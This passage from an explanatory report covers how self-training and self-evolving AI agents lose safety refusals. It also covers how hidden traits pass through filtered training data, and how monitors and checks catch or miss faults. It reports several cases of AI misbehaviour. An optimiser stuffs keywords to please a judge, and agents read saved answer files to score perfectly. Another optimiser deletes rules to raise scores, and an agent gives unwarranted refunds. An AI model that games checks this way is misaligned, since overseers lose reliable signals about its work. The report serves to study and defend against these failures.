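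*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) applied two self-training algorithms to models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, which at first refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps, and to about 70% to 75% after 500 steps.

It is unclear whether the self-generated data caused the decline or any further training would have done the same. Shao and colleagues found a decline even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. They cite earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, and suggest that such training is shallow and easily weakened. But they did not train the same models for the same number of steps on coding problems written by people. If safety fell less in that control, the self-generated data would be part of the cause, whereas an equal decline would mean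 the cause was fine-tuning in general. Some of the Absolute-Zero models started from base versions, which had not yet been trained as assistants, so they are weaker evidence about the loss of trained refusals than AgentGen and SEAgent are.

The Absolute-Zero result also shows a limit of outcome checks. Running the code confirmed that the answers were correct, but no part of the reward depended on refusing harmful requests. The airline agent could likewise stop protecting passengers' addresses if it practised only on bookings and its developer checked only the database.

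### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they call subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a teacher model in its prompt that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a student, a second copy of the original model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

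Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then had it solve school mathematics problems. They removed every wrong answer and every solution with a sign of misalignment. A student trained on the remaining solutions still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder. Students of normal teachers gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

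The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this, and for a squared-error loss the argument is short. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let the matrix $M$ describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts change with its weights, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $M\Delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by $\eta M^\top M\Delta$, and

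$$\Delta \cdot \big(\eta M^\top M \Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert M\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore cannot move away from the teacher in this direction, whatever the prompts are about, and will almost always move towards it. The theorem covers one small step and does not predict how much of a trait the student will acquire.

The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in open models it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. These findings offer only limited reassurance to developers of agents, who often train with LoRA and normally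 use the same system prompt in training and in operation.

A critic can pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B write five number lists for each prompt and used a second copy as the judge. The chosen list was the one whose probability rose most when the judge was told to love a certain animal, and the rejected list was the one whose probability rose least. The researchers trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The first student gave the animal a higher probability than the second did on 82% of test questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas.

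When the same judge had to state a choice between two lists, as a self-critic would, the figures were 0%, 12% and 34%. The preference did not pass on in the expected direction. Judges fine-tuned to have the preference gave mixed results. Written verdicts may therefore carry less hidden information than probabilities, although the test was preliminary.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a judge model's preferences can pass to a student model through the judge's scores during GRPO. The students, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote invented words or numbers, and the judge scored the text by the probability it assigned to it. A preference for an animal passed on in 17 of 48 settings, but the changes were small and rarely affected the students' sampled answers. The transfer disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the score that differed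 between judges with different preferences. They detected no transfer from judges in another model family or from larger judges in the same family. They also tested judges told to love harsh or rude answers. These judges shifted one student's description of its own manner by at most about one percentage point in the choices it implied, and in some settings the shift went against the judge's preference.

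A critic built from the same base model as the actor meets the main condition for subliminal learning. If they also share weights and a prompt, $\Delta$ is zero and the actor can't pick up new traits from the critic, though training can still strengthen a trait they already share. The risk is greater when the critic has a different prompt or has been trained separately. For example, if a developer tells the airline's critic to suspect customers of lying, training on its corrected actions could make the actor more suspicious, even if every correction is right and none mentions lying.

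None of these studies tested that case. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) comes closer. It uses DPO pairs in which one model writes both answers to an ordinary question, the chosen one with a prompt about owls and the rejected one without it. But these are single replies, not corrections to an agent's actions. Using a different base model is not a complete defence. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes preference pairs, selected from a large public dataset, that look unrelated to a trait such as flattery but still produce it in student models from other families when used for training.

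### The same risks without a change to the weights

Keeping the critiques in the prompt, without changing the weights, seems to avoid passing on hidden traits. When Cloud and colleagues put the teacher's data in a model's prompt instead of training on it, the model's favourite animal never changed. But reward hacking and the loss of safety habits both occur in agents whose weights stay fixed.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on months of running systems that review contracts and code and rewrite their own prompts. In one system, the judge favoured explanations that contained certain legal keywords. The optimiser, a model that proposes changes to the prompt, added an instruction for the agent to fill its explanations with those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faults in contracts.

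Agents can also become less safe as their memory grows. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model store strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise found that memories of harmless tasks made attacks on agents more successful, and that the agents did not recover as they gained experience.

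In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied the problem using a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, finances and health records. Depending on the run, the agent could rewrite its instructions, its memory or its tools. It completed five tasks with feedback, then took five safety tests during which it could not make further changes. In one case, the agent built a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked to, so a later task could expose them by default.

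The agents that had changed themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while otherwise identical agents that had not failed none. These figures greatly exaggerate the difference in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for tasks that the unchanged agent would pass and the changed one would fail. Across every version of the tasks they tried, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24%). Even this comparison includes tasks revised during that search, so it is good evidence that such failures exist but poor evidence of how common they are. The changed agents also completed more of the final tasks (47.2% compared with 35.7%), so a developer who measured only completion would have kept the changes.

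### How easily a developer can see and undo a fault

One of Wahi's cases shows an advantage of prompts. A bug in a data-loading program labelled some faulty contract text as compliant, including an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge had no authority to question the wrong label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job.

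Anyone comparing the old and new prompts would see that the tax rules were missing and could restore them. If the developer had trained the agent's weights on the same label, only a test that included such an agreement with the correct label would reveal the change.

Developers can trace stored experience in the same way. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, then abruptly began acting against the company's interests. The logs showed that it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A developer can delete that one memory, whereas restoring earlier weights would also discard the useful lessons learned since.

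Readable text may still go unread, and some faults are hard to recognise. Das and colleagues built a monitor that checked the agent's written reasoning for signs of risk. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool's code.

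### Safeguards before new weights go into use

An outcome check limits reward hacking because an agent that leaves the database wrong fails, however polite its replies are. But the check protects only what it measures. The airline's check could also fail any attempt in which the agent reveals another passenger's details, which would give the agent an incentive to keep protecting them. The agent must also have no access to the expected answers. In Wahi's early tests, agents found saved answer files and scored 100% on a set of contract tasks, but only 68.1% when they couldn't access the files. One task exposed the cheating because its reference answer was so absurd that no honest agent would give it. Wahi now deliberately includes such tasks, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

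Safety tests before each release address the gradual loss of refusals more directly. Shao and colleagues recommend these tests but did not evaluate them as a safeguard. Their measurements every ten steps suggest that regular testing would reveal the decline while it was still small. The tests should use the system prompt the agent will run with, because the student models in Nief and colleagues' experiments could look normal under a different one.

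Developers also need to compare each new version with the original model, not just with the version before it. A fall in the refusal rate from 97% to 95% on 400 harmful requests is a difference of eight requests. That is about 1.4 standard errors if the two results are independent, so it could easily be chance. A developer who accepted ten such falls in a row would have lost 20 points, even though no single comparison showed a clear failure.

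The evidence for adding safety data is modest. Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute-Zero model a short round of safety training after its self-training. Its rate of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. They did not try mixing safety examples into the self-training, which might prevent some of the loss. Either method could also make an agent refuse requests that the rules allow.

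People can review a sample of the preference pairs before training. If 1% of the pairs contain a visible fault, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one. If the share is 0.1%, the chance is 18%. Reviewers could do better than random sampling by concentrating on the highest-scoring actions and comparing early ones with late ones. Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent that searches training records in roughly this way, without access to the planted biases. The agent detected reward hacking in all six runs where it occurred, while monitors that looked at one step at a time missed three. The comparison included only runs with reward hacking, so it does not measure false alarms.

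Human reviewers cannot be expected to catch a hidden trait, because each example looks normal. One possible tool, from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searches for a prompt that describes the trait a set of preference pairs would teach. It recovered prompts that reflected the hidden traits even when the student came from a different model family. Kim and Choi propose testing the judge before training, by measuring whether a named trait affects its scores and whether those scores would push the student towards that trait. In their experiments on rudeness, harshness and persuasiveness, the test correctly identified three settings with no transfer. Both methods are new, and the judge test can find only traits that somebody has thought to name.

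Keeping earlier versions lets a developer undo a bad update if a test detects it. The best evidence comes from work on prompts. Over about 50 rounds of Wahi's prompt optimisation, automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Shao and colleagues recommend the same practice for weights, again without testing it. Restoring earlier weights does not undo what the agent has already done, such as cancelling a booking or leaking an address. The developer should also discard any training data that the faulty version wrote, because Cloud and colleagues' results suggest that such data could pass the fault on to the next version, even after a filter has removed every visible sign of it.
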